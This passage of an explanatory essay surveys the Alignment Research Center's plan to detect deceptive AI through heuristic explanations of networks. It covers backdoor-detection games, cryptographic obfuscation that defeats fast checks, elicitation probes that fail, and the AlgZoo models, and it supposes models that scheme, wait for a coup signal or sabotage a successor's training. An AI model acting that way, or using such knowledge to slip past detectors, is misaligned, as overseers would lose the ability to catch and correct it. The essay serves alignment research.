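If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, d, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

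max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means a quantity that is proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The defender therefore wins almost every game if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Rare triggers are easier to detect than common ones, because the defender can learn more about the original function before running into an altered answer.

To win, the defender runs the function on a random sample of inputs, uses the answers to predict f's output on the suspicious input, and checks whether the function it received gives that output. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Suppose d is 100 and the functions differ on one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has less than a 20 percent chance of including an altered answer, and a prediction from a clean sample is wrong at most 0.05 percent of the time on average. With enough votes, the defender loses fewer than 0.2 percent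 of games.

Christiano and colleagues find this strategy unsatisfying as a defense against deceptive alignment. A similar learning process is supposed to have produced the deceptive model, so a copy trained on its answers might be deceptive too. The random trigger is also unrealistic, since a deceptive model's triggers would come from its training and design.

### When no fast check exists

The general strategy takes exponential time, though a faster version exists whenever the functions in the class can be learned quickly from examples. But for the class of all circuits of manageable size, Christiano and colleagues proved that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing. They made the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent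 programs it came from.

In the proof, f is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to produce answers that look random. To make f*, the attacker alters the key so that it no longer reveals the answer at the trigger, writes the opposite answer for the trigger into the program, and scrambles the result. The defender has the whole program but can't efficiently find out whether the answer on this input comes from the key or was written in by hand. (With unlimited time, the defender would almost always win this same game.)

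A fast check on single inputs therefore can't work for every possible network if it uses only the finished network and the input. A defender with the original key would win easily, though, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might help developers in a similar way. This supports ARC's plan to build the explanation during training, because the explanation could preserve information that nobody can efficiently recover from the finished weights. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in the proof, but it might produce weights that are obscure in a looser sense, which could also make explanations hard to find.

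### A check that uses the mechanism

Decision trees have a fast check that depends on how the function reached its answer. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and each bit determines which one it reads next, until it reaches an endpoint with an answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, all inputs are equally likely, and f and f* differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰.

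Let a and b be the numbers of bits that f and f* read before answering on the trigger. At least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ matches the trigger on every bit that either tree reads. The trees disagree on all such inputs, so a + b must be at least 60. On a random input, f reads 30 or more bits less than once in a million times, so a is almost certainly below 30, and b must then be above 30. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the tree reads 30 or more bits.

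Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense. It raises an alarm when the answer came from a part of the tree that ordinary inputs almost never reach, and it does so without running the tree on another input. It is a small working example of what ARC wants, although the defender doesn't have to search for an explanation, because a tree's structure is already easy to read.

The same idea is harder to apply to logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats a check for gates receiving unusual combinations of inputs. Its answer is altered on only one input, the trigger, yet every gate receives each possible combination at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. An equivalent formula has a part that is true only if every input bit except the last is true, and this part would expose the trigger. A detector that examines a network piece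 by piece could fail to find a trigger in the same way, while a good explanation might describe the computation in a form that reveals it. Christiano and colleagues had few other examples of mechanistic defenses, and left open whether a fast defense exists for shallow circuits.

### Asking for the truth directly

If developers could reliably extract a model's knowledge, they would have less need to compare the reasons for its outputs. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the correct answer even when the model was answering as Bob. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 75 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's hard questions.

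In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used three challenges to test whether such methods still work under more realistic conditions. Some of the methods are trained on labels from an easy task, in the hope that the training carries over to a hard one. Others use no labels and look for answers that are consistent with one another, for example by requiring a statement and its denial to receive opposite scores. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges.

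One challenge was to ignore a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. This failure is a small version of the human simulator, which reports what a person believes. On a set of political statements, every method except one group of combined probes tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even though the question in the prompt was about accuracy.

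Another challenge was to find malicious computer commands after training on examples that were at least 99 percent safe. ARC's test has a similar imbalance, because its training set should contain almost no tampering. Only a probe trained on a separate number-comparison task scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights but 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

The last challenge mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods should have been much less confident about the opinions, but were about equally confident about both. According to a March 2026 summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, one method marked every liberal answer as correct. Combining many probes or mixing the two approaches only sometimes helped.

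Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and they acknowledge that some of their datasets are artificial. They also warn that these failures can go unnoticed. People need such methods most when they have no correct answers to check the results against, so they might not learn that a method has failed until after a disaster.

### How far statistics can go

Anomaly detectors carry the same danger. The gap in activations predicts whether a detector will work, but developers can't measure it without examples of the abnormal behavior, which they wouldn't have. If a detector raises no alarm, they can't tell whether the model is behaving normally or the detector is missing the difference.

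The experiments support a limited form of ARC's hope. When researchers deliberately train two ways of answering into a model, they can often tell which one produced an answer, sometimes even when both give the same answer. But a detector with a high average score is not enough for the vault, because a search procedure there considers many plans. If the detector misses one tampering plan in ten, and its misses are independent, a search that tries 100 such plans will almost certainly find one it misses.

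## Whether explanations of trained networks can be found

A heuristic explanation might catch a plan that a statistical detector misses, but only if someone can produce the explanation. ARC's hope of producing explanations for large networks rests on the claims that every surprising fact about a computation has an explanation of reasonable length, and that finding the explanation takes little more work than finding the fact.

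An explanation can exist and still be too hard to find. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and publishes the result. The two factors are a very short explanation of why the published number is not prime, but working them out from that number can take far longer than multiplying them did. The person who chose the primes could have written them down with almost no effort, which is roughly what ARC wants to do while a network trains. In August 2026, Christiano thought it very likely that explanations exist, but put the chance that finding them is practical at less than 50 percent.

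### The no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians are almost certain that each digit of π appears equally often in the long run, but when Timothy Gowers wrote *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), nobody had proved this, or even that the digits don't eventually become all 0s and 1s. Gowers attributes mathematicians' confidence to what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. A bias in the digits would need a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits. People have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding a bias.

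Sometimes an apparent coincidence does occur. The number e^(π√163) equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925, and the chance of landing so close to a whole number by luck is roughly one in a trillion. Number theory explains why it is so close. The number is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and whose other terms are tiny.

An explanation of why something is true doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this happens, but when ARC cited the example in 2025, the known proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

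Gowers applies the principle only to natural statements, and he considers a statement more natural the less it depends on arbitrary constants. A trained network consists of billions of learned constants, so statements about its behavior are very unnatural by this standard. Instead of judging naturalness, ARC counts the bits needed to pick out a case, as Hilton explained in an online discussion. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of happening, about ten will happen by luck, and those need no explanation. ARC expects a reason only when a coincidence is too unlikely for that amount of selection to explain.

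### A conjecture about circuits

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in February 2025, makes the idea precise for reversible circuits. A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into another of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. ARC considers circuits on 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

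Suppose n is 10, so the strings have 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ when n is 10. Yet some circuits do have property P. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

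ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some structure that accounts for it, and that a fairly short message can point the structure out. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm V, which reads a circuit and an advice string π, such that:

- For every circuit with property P, some π makes V accept. The length of π grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.
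- For 99 percent of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice doesn't have to prove that the circuit has property P. For example, if a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n, far fewer cases matter, and the chance of property P rises to about 37 percent. Pointing out the unchanged bits should be enough for V to accept, even though many circuits of this kind lack the property. If the conjecture required V to reject every circuit without property P, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever no input makes a circuit do a certain thing, there is a short proof that none does. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP = coNP is false.

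The evidence for the weaker conjecture is thin. ARC generated small random circuits with property P, and the structure responsible was obvious on inspection. It also proved a similar statement about the number of triangles in a graph, but concluded that the setting was too simple to be interesting. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. A follow-up, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. If the assumption holds, refuting any of those versions would also refute the original.

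Even a proof of the conjecture would leave ARC far from its goal, because the conjecture is about reversible circuits and would allow an explanation of a trillion-weight network to contain a trillion times a trillion numbers. ARC suspects that a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size is enough. ARC hasn't worked on the conjecture directly for some time, but its belief in the wider program partly depends on the conjecture, and a refutation might lead ARC to change direction.

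### Doubts about whether explanations exist

Matolcsi considers the no-coincidence principle dubious, though at least somewhat plausible. ARC's researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a heuristic explanation that didn't seem much more complex than the statement itself. Matolcsi is not convinced that they succeeded with the Basel problem (showing that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6) or with Jacobi's formula for how many ways a number can be written as a sum of four squares.

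The Hadamard conjecture worried Matolcsi more. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. If we presume the pairs of rows are unrelated, large tables of this kind should not exist, so their existence at every such size would be an enormous coincidence. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that it is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found, which Matolcsi calls an awkward foundation for an alignment program. Without a formal language for heuristic arguments, or a definition of simplicity, nobody can say whether these three cases are exceptions.

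A commenter on ARC's conjecture objected more generally that some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that many facts about simple programs may have no explanation shorter than running the program. ARC replied that a heuristic argument can be much shorter than a proof, and that most arbitrary facts, such as a program stopping after exactly 100 steps, aren't surprising and so don't need explaining. The commenter answered that any formal system for heuristic arguments will also have blind spots. ARC's reply covers ordinary arbitrary facts, but it doesn't rule out a few very surprising ones that have no short explanation.

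Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, left thinking that the whole idea was confused, because statistical estimates and logical proofs seemed to be separate subjects that ARC had joined by a trick. Vaintrob withdrew this criticism in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Vaintrob had been missing the no-coincidence principle. A circuit may always output 0 for a statistical reason. For example, the output may depend on only three input bits, so there are eight cases, and the chance that all eight give 0 is 1 in 256. The reason may also be logical. For example, the circuit may search for a counterexample to a theorem and output 0 because none exists. A complete theory of reasons has to cover both kinds, and combinations of them.

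Vaintrob still expects the most ambitious form of the principle to fail. Some true statements have no proof, so some reasons will stay mysterious, and cryptography can hide others. Vaintrob also thought ARC lacked results exciting enough to show that the field was productive, and advised it to focus less on universal questions and more on particular systems. The defense therefore shows that ARC is asking a meaningful question, but adds little evidence that large networks have explanations people could use.

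### Learning the explanation along with the model

Christiano made an early argument, in a December 2022 ARC post, that explanations can be found without excessive computation. If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, and developers found the model by trying settings at random, they could find the explanation the same way in no more time. Real training improves the model in small steps, so the argument then requires that a small change in the model should need only a small change in the explanation.

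An explanation can be larger than what it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to state, but explaining a correlation in it might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano reasoned that a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it appears often enough in the simulation, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should come across it. He concluded that finding an explanation plausibly takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He had no strong argument for this, but knew of no clear counterexample.

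By 2026 he was also arguing from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex ones, so perhaps it can explain those too, if researchers learn how to set up the search. Gowers offers some support by suggesting that greater coincidences are on average easier to explain. But the coincidences he discusses typically have one striking reason, whereas a language model's success may be the sum of millions of small coincidences, each with its own reason.

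The plan has also become more definite. In 2025, ARC imagined a single estimator, G(X|π). It now imagines a family of estimators, written

G_m(X|π),

where m is the amount of computation available. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty, as in ARC's results on random weights. If the network has a trillion trained weights, π should contain roughly a trillion numbers and help with typical questions about the network. Someone who hunts through a billion questions for one that the estimator gets wrong has made a 30-bit choice, so ARC would allow about 30 more bits of advice for that question.

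Separating m from π is meant to answer one of Matolcsi's main objections. In the 2025 version of the plan, the search for explanations had a limited budget, so someone had to decide which behaviors to explain first. Matolcsi saw no way to ensure that the search would reach signs of deception before the budget ran out. In the new version, π is supposed to record everything the network has learned, so nobody has to choose which behaviors to explain first. Details that follow no pattern stay out of π, and the estimator captures more of them as m increases. Christiano concedes that this change makes the program look much more ambitious. The difficulty has moved to recording a whole network.

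Nobody knows what the advice π should look like. Mike Winer's best guess, in ARC's 2026 overview, is some form of compression. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, illustrates the difficulty. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determines every weight. But running that program means repeating the whole training, so it is too slow to be a good explanation. Winer suggests that π might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He calls many of these thoughts half-baked and says ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

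### Weights that nobody can read

The theorem about backdoors uses a kind of scrambling that defeats every fast check. Most cryptographers believe such scrambling is possible, and it would also defeat a search for explanations that started from a network's finished weights. An explanation would still exist, consisting of the original program and the recipe for scrambling it, but nobody could find it.

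ARC hopes to get around this by watching the network train. Whenever the network learned something, the explanation would incorporate it too. This might be a fact about the world, such as that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, or a rule of thumb for playing Go. If the model later used the chemical in a harmful plan, the estimated probability of catastrophe would rise, even if no person knew about the chemical's effect. According to the overview, developers can probably extract all such facts this way.

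This avoids the worst case in the theorem, where an attacker scrambles a finished program, but it doesn't guarantee that each step of training is readable. One step changes many weights very slightly, and a skill may build up over thousands of steps, none of which contains a recognizable piece of it. A network might also learn from data that already contains scrambled code.

Matolcsi also sees a practical problem if ARC brings a finished method to a company that no longer trains models from scratch and just keeps adapting a base model from 2024. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, the plan could then fail unless the company agreed to train a new model, because the explanation would have to begin during pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text. At that stage there is no vault or diamond to ask about, so ARC would first explain why the model predicts text well and then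 adapt that explanation as the company trains the model for particular tasks. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, because the model's own abilities carry over in the same way, but finds it very daunting.

### Predicting rare failures and training them away

The overview describes how developers would use these explanations:

1. They monitor training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
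2. They convert the structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. They combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe. This includes indirect causes, such as a model that sabotages the training of its successor.
4. They train the model to lower the estimate.

An estimator that worked from the model's structure would be useful because it could detect a danger too rare to show up in tests. Training could then reduce that danger without anyone having to observe a catastrophe first.

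Winer agrees that the plan is roughly to train a second model that developers know to be honest. They would use this model to align the ordinary network, which they would then deploy because it performs better for its cost.

The estimates would have to be extremely accurate. One of Matolcsi's objections is that the estimator's errors could be larger than the small probabilities it needs to detect. If an estimate can be off by one in a million, it can't distinguish a model that causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses from one that never does. The estimator would also have to stay accurate while training exploited its mistakes. The results on random networks don't test this, since nobody had trained those networks to lower the estimate.

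### AlgZoo

Progress on explaining trained networks is easiest to judge from *AlgZoo*, a collection of models that ARC released in January 2026. The models have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC chose such tasks because they are purely mathematical, so in principle everything can be explained.

ARC has spent most of its effort on models that read a list of random numbers and report the position of the second largest. Each model is a recurrent network, which reads the numbers one at a time and updates a few stored values after every number. An explanation has to yield a mechanistic estimate of how often the model is right.

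| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller one. The 10-weight model gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the model is always right. In the other two, it would always be right if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,000. The model therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost equal, about once in 13,000 tries. ARC reached this figure with a few calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

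The explanation also does well under surprise accounting. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions adds 4, and their near-equality in the other two adds about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly as much selection as training applied. The analysis also led ARC to build a better network by hand, with every weight equal to +1 or −1. This network scores the positions x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁ and never makes a mistake.

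Checking every region doesn't work for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-weight model, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights, and its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling.

The 432-weight model needs a different approach. ARC found one neuron that stores approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another that stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. Three more neurons help to calculate what the maximum would be if one number were left out, which is useful for finding the second largest. In the list 3, 7, 5, leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives a maximum of 7, but leaving out the 7 gives 5, the second largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99 percent of the time.

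But the trained model has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match 11 of them to parts of the handmade one. Those 11 have denser connections, and small errors in the approximate descriptions accumulate. Outsiders have since described more of the network. One found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula involving the largest number so far, the second largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. They found this by observing the neurons on sample inputs, but ARC wants someone to deduce such relationships from the weights. Another person told Christiano that a private tool computes the model's accuracy from its weights, but did not say how much computation it uses. ARC's challenge requires comparing that amount with the computation sampling uses.

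People can find explanations of very small trained networks by hand. ARC regards this as a warm-up for developing an algorithm that finds them automatically, and no such algorithm exists. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that ARC could not yet succeed even with the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a "huge milestone". Up to November, ARC had not published an explanation of a larger trained network on its blog. A trillion-weight model is more than two billion times the size of the one ARC tried and failed to explain.

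Researchers could next try to explain the small network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. They would first have to estimate who wins from a given position when both sides move at random, more accurately than they could by playing out games. They could then try to explain why the network's evaluations match the results. Christiano thinks success would be about halfway to explaining a language model.

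### The odds

Matolcsi reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. Matolcsi put the chance at about 0 percent, while admitting that this might sound overconfident, and added that with any higher estimate, the stakes would have been a reason to stay at ARC. The estimate therefore partly reflects a decision not to act on small probabilities. Matolcsi still saw a decent chance that the work would produce some useful technique along the way.

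Christiano estimates a chance of about 10 percent that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Achieving them requires an automatic and efficient way to explain trained models, an extension of it to models trained on real-world data, and estimates good enough to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He regards the program as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he thinks has a 20 to 30 percent chance of happening. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

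All these numbers are personal judgments, and Christiano's includes a deadline that the earlier ones may not have. But the program has become easier to test. Christiano thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. Winer writes that good toy examples of structure turned into advice would be a huge win, and that continued failure to produce them would be a "huge red flag". Matolcsi says that a single method that explains several trained networks performing different tasks would bring back some hope.

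## Facts about the world that an explanation must take as given

ARC studied networks that find the second largest number partly because everything about that task is mathematical. A language model has learned from text about the world, and some of what it does has no deeper reason inside the network. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, called this the biggest fear about finding explanations. ARC's researchers often postponed their hardest questions until they could deal with this problem, and Matolcsi came to think the program would probably fail here. ARC recommended Matolcsi's essays for understanding the objections to its plans. Matolcsi warns that the essays may misrepresent ARC in places, having never fully understood how Christiano and Xu think about the program.

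### Where an explanation may stop

If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the model continues with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election, the economic conditions that influenced it, and earlier causes going back to the Big Bang. The network's weights record only that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". This pattern is an empirical regularity, a fact that a model learned from data and that cannot be explained from its weights. An explanation of why the model predicts text well has to take such facts as given.

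But developers might then also take it as given that the model behaves nicely when a prompt asks it to, since it did so throughout testing. An explanation that stopped there couldn't be used to distinguish an honest model from a deceptively aligned one, because it would fit both equally well. We can't separate this pattern from the "Obama" one by reliability or by whether it has a deeper cause, because both patterns are very reliable and both have deeper causes.

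In 2025, ARC planned to have an automated search build the explanation piece by piece, without drawing a sharp line between what the explanation had to cover and what it could take as given. The search would be limited to a fixed percentage of the computation used for training. A scoring rule would measure the value of each piece, so the search would find the important and easy pieces first. ARC hoped that by the time the search reached its limit, it would have explained everything that could hide deception.

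The language of explanations would therefore have to treat the two patterns differently. "Obama follows Barack" would work like an axiom, and the search would gain nothing by looking for a deeper explanation of it. "The model behaves nicely in tests" would have to break down easily into claims such as "the model wants power" and "behaving nicely in tests helps it get power", if the model actually reasoned that way. Matolcsi knew of no good way to construct such a language and doubted that it was possible.

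### Apples and the Moon

Suppose a model knows and uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but knows no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. But if the search for explanations favors such derivations, it might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's physics. This could take arbitrarily more computation than training did, and the search might never reach the deception.

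ARC could limit the search to explaining the model's thinking and leave out facts about the world. Matolcsi doubts this would help, because the two are probably hard to separate inside a network. Developers also need some of the model's knowledge about the world. If a model is waiting for a signal to start a coup, for example, they need to know how likely the signal is. And like people, a model may be unable to explain many things about its own thinking, so the search could waste its budget there too.

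The search could instead be credited only for explaining what the model itself understands. Matolcsi worries that this treats the model too much like a person. It is hard to say what a network with a few hundred weights "understands" about finding the second largest number.

A supporter of ARC's plan replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A language model can't separately memorize that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object, so it learns something more general, but it does memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack". No one specifies which facts gradient descent should memorize and which it should compress. A search for explanations that closely paralleled training might make the same choices, treating a fact as basic only if the model did. The supporter argued that the search would not treat deception as basic, because deception is intentional and the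 model would have reasons for it.

Matolcsi was not persuaded. Training favors whatever lowers the loss, and this does not necessarily rule out scheming. The search would have to reliably explain the scheming, even though this would not help predict the model's performance, while ignoring countless other details that are equally unhelpful. This is a strong objection to a search with limited resources. If scheming produces the good behavior, a complete explanation has to include it, but "the model behaves nicely" is a much simpler explanation that predicts the same loss.

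### Working backward from a catastrophe

ARC also considered using a definition of catastrophe to direct the search. It assumed that developers had a detector that could reliably judge whether an action would be catastrophic but was too slow to check every action. With a fast detector, they could just block the catastrophic actions. A weaker, trusted model might serve as the detector if it had enough time to reason about each action.

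Developers would then treat the untrusted model and the detector as one large network and explain why it so rarely outputs "catastrophic". The search for an explanation could ignore anything that didn't affect the verdict. It would need to connect apples with the Moon only if a catastrophe depended on the connection.

Most of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there relied on this assumption, although ARC mainly saw it as a stepping stone. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no method for tracing the verdict back through the detector to the relevant parts of the model, and having a detector brought it little closer to directing the search. It is also unclear whether a trusted model would stay trustworthy through a very long deliberation, perhaps among many copies of itself.

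### Trying to leave the real world out

A commenter on Matolcsi's essay suggested that a catastrophe detector could make the question of how often a model causes a catastrophe entirely mathematical. A generative network would turn random numbers into realistic inputs, and another network would define what counts as a catastrophe. The answer would then depend only on known weights and a known source of randomness.

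Matolcsi replied that the generative network must itself be trained on real data, so its weights will contain the same kind of unexplained facts. The search for an explanation might end up being spent on why that network produces the inputs it does. The approach also fails for an agent that uses a search engine or talks to people, because no formula describes what they will send back. The commenter argued that explaining the generative network need not take much work, since developers have to train it anyway. Matolcsi accepted that the amount of work was not a separate problem, but pointed out that ARC would still have to explain a network trained on real data.

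Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice president of research, defended a more limited goal in the same discussion. He argued that if ARC could develop heuristic arguments that apply convincingly to neural networks, they would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's plans for using them changed. Matolcsi asked for an example of a convincing application that would have many uses without requiring a solution to the problem of empirical regularities.

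After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the problem, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. The only exception they found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. Hilton did not find this compelling, because its value would be limited and even a purely formal event might turn out to depend on empirical regularities. Hilton still thought that these regularities were no harder to deal with than heuristic explanations in general, and that the problem would become more concrete once ARC had explanations to work with, but now agreed that ARC should to some extent work on the regularities and the explanations in parallel.

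### The value of a queen

In 2026, after returning to ARC, Christiano replied to Matolcsi's essay and proposed a different boundary for what an explanation can take as given. When Matolcsi wrote the essay, ARC expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, as having no further explanation. Christiano agrees that this was worrying. If an explanation can take the value of a queen as given, it is hard to say why it can't also take as given that "the model tells the truth".

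ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely computational. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess and how the players choose their moves, so an explanation should be able to derive it. In Christiano's example, a model playing a particular opponent is 96.2 percent less likely to win if it loses its queen. A mechanistic estimate should predict this figure more accurately than playing out a number of games would. Only facts about data from an unknown source have to be learned by observation.

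In the "Barack Obama" example, the explanation can take as given that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in text, since this is a fact about the data. But it has to derive the fact that these weights output "Obama" after "Barack", since this is a fact about the network. Together, the two facts explain why the model predicts this word well. The explanation also has to derive the model's nice behavior in tests, however reliable it is, because the network computes that behavior too.

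ARC now wants to explain everything a network has learned. In principle, this settles where to draw the line between what must be explained and what can be taken as given. It also makes failure easier to recognize, because ARC can no longer dismiss an unexplained computation as an empirical regularity, and it means nobody has to divide limited effort between deception and other behaviors. But ARC has not yet done this even for its 432-weight network.

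Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but no longer followed ARC's work closely enough to respond to it.

### Why "the model is nice" is not a simple fact

The explanation could still assume the model's good behavior by treating it as a fact about the data. Suppose the source of the inputs picks cases at random but discards every case in which a model M would misbehave. M would then always behave well, and the explanation would be a fact about where the inputs came from.

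Christiano answers that ARC should prefer simpler facts. The hypothesis that the source throws out certain cases has to describe M to specify those cases, so it is about as complicated as M itself, and no reasonable learning method would adopt it. By comparison, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up very few of a model's weights. ARC wants to derive the model's performance from a huge collection of such facts, which would correspond very roughly to part of the model.

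We can use surprise accounting to see how strong this preference might be. Suppose describing M takes a trillion bits, and an explanation without the strange hypothesis makes nice behavior 99 percent likely in each test. Each nice response then carries about 0.0145 bits of surprise. The strange hypothesis would remove that surprise, but the savings would make up for the hypothesis's length only after about 70 trillion tests.

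This works only if hypotheses about the data can't refer to M. If they could, "M behaves nicely on all these inputs" would be a very short hypothesis. The separation is harder to maintain once people are using M, because they reply to its answers and quote them back to it, so its later inputs depend on what it computes.

Some data has no simpler explanation than a list of its input-output pairs, as when someone assigns a random output to every input. Christiano accepts this, but he expects the behavior of models that could be misaligned to follow from their internal machinery for planning, memory and inference, together with a much smaller set of facts about the data.

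### Learning about the data from samples

Developers have to learn facts about the data from samples, since no one can deduce from a network's structure how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC's 2026 overview gives a simple example of how developers could combine sampling with deduction. If the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown average, developers can estimate the average from samples and then calculate how the model behaves on the whole curve.

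Suppose the variance is 1, the true average is 0, and the model misbehaves whenever its input is above 3, which happens for about one in 740 inputs. Developers who ran the model on 100 samples would probably see no misbehavior. But they could use the same samples to estimate the average input to within about 0.1. If they also knew from the model's structure that it misbehaves above 3, they could estimate the frequency of misbehavior with a typical error of about a third of its true value.

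The improvement depends on the inputs following a bell curve. If extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve predicts, the estimate will be too low, and 100 samples might not reveal the mistake. For realistic data, the overview suggests starting from richer assumptions, for example that the inputs come from a generative network of a certain depth whose weights are unknown. It reports that mechanistic methods often seem able to beat sampling under such an assumption. ARC has spent very little time on these problems, but now sees them as well-defined technical questions.

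ARC trusts such samples because nothing has shaped nature to fool people, but this reason is less convincing when other AI systems produce the data. A model may read web pages that another model wrote, or exchange messages with other agents, and training has also shaped those systems to look good to people. ARC could try to explain the other systems as well, but it would need access to them, and probably to their training.

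In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano acknowledges that ARC will have to describe the real world with learned hypotheses, and that these need to stay accurate in new situations. ARC plans to learn these hypotheses separately from its mechanistic analysis of the models that act on them. This should be safer than trusting a model's behavior, since a list of facts about the data has no goals. But a hypothesis that can predict what people will say in a long conversation might itself have to be a large network, which ARC would then need some reason to trust.

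Christiano is fairly confident that this part of the plan will work. He thinks ARC could test it quickly after learning to explain networks in purely computational settings, and that if ARC fails, it will probably fail in those settings first. Starting with this simpler case makes sense, but success there would leave Matolcsi's biggest fear mostly untested, because purely computational tasks contain no facts that an explanation has to take from the world.

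### Calculators, search engines and people

Many AI systems rely on things outside the network. A model's success may depend on whether the interpreter that runs its code works, what is on the web when it searches, or how people behave when it asks them for help. The model's weights can't contain everything about these things. As Matolcsi remembers it, ARC concluded that the explanation should contain as much about them as the model knows.

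Matolcsi never understood how this fit with ARC's aim of explaining the model's actual success. A model's beliefs about a calculator might explain why it expects to get the right answer, but the model gets the right answer because the calculator works.

In the 2026 reply, Christiano says the goal is still to explain the actual success. The explanation would include facts about the environment, such as the fact that typing an expression into the calculator gives an accurate result. Developers would learn these facts with ordinary machine learning methods and judge them by how well they predict certain intermediate quantities. The facts wouldn't have to predict every word of a web page, for example, if the explanation depended only on how often the page contains the answer.

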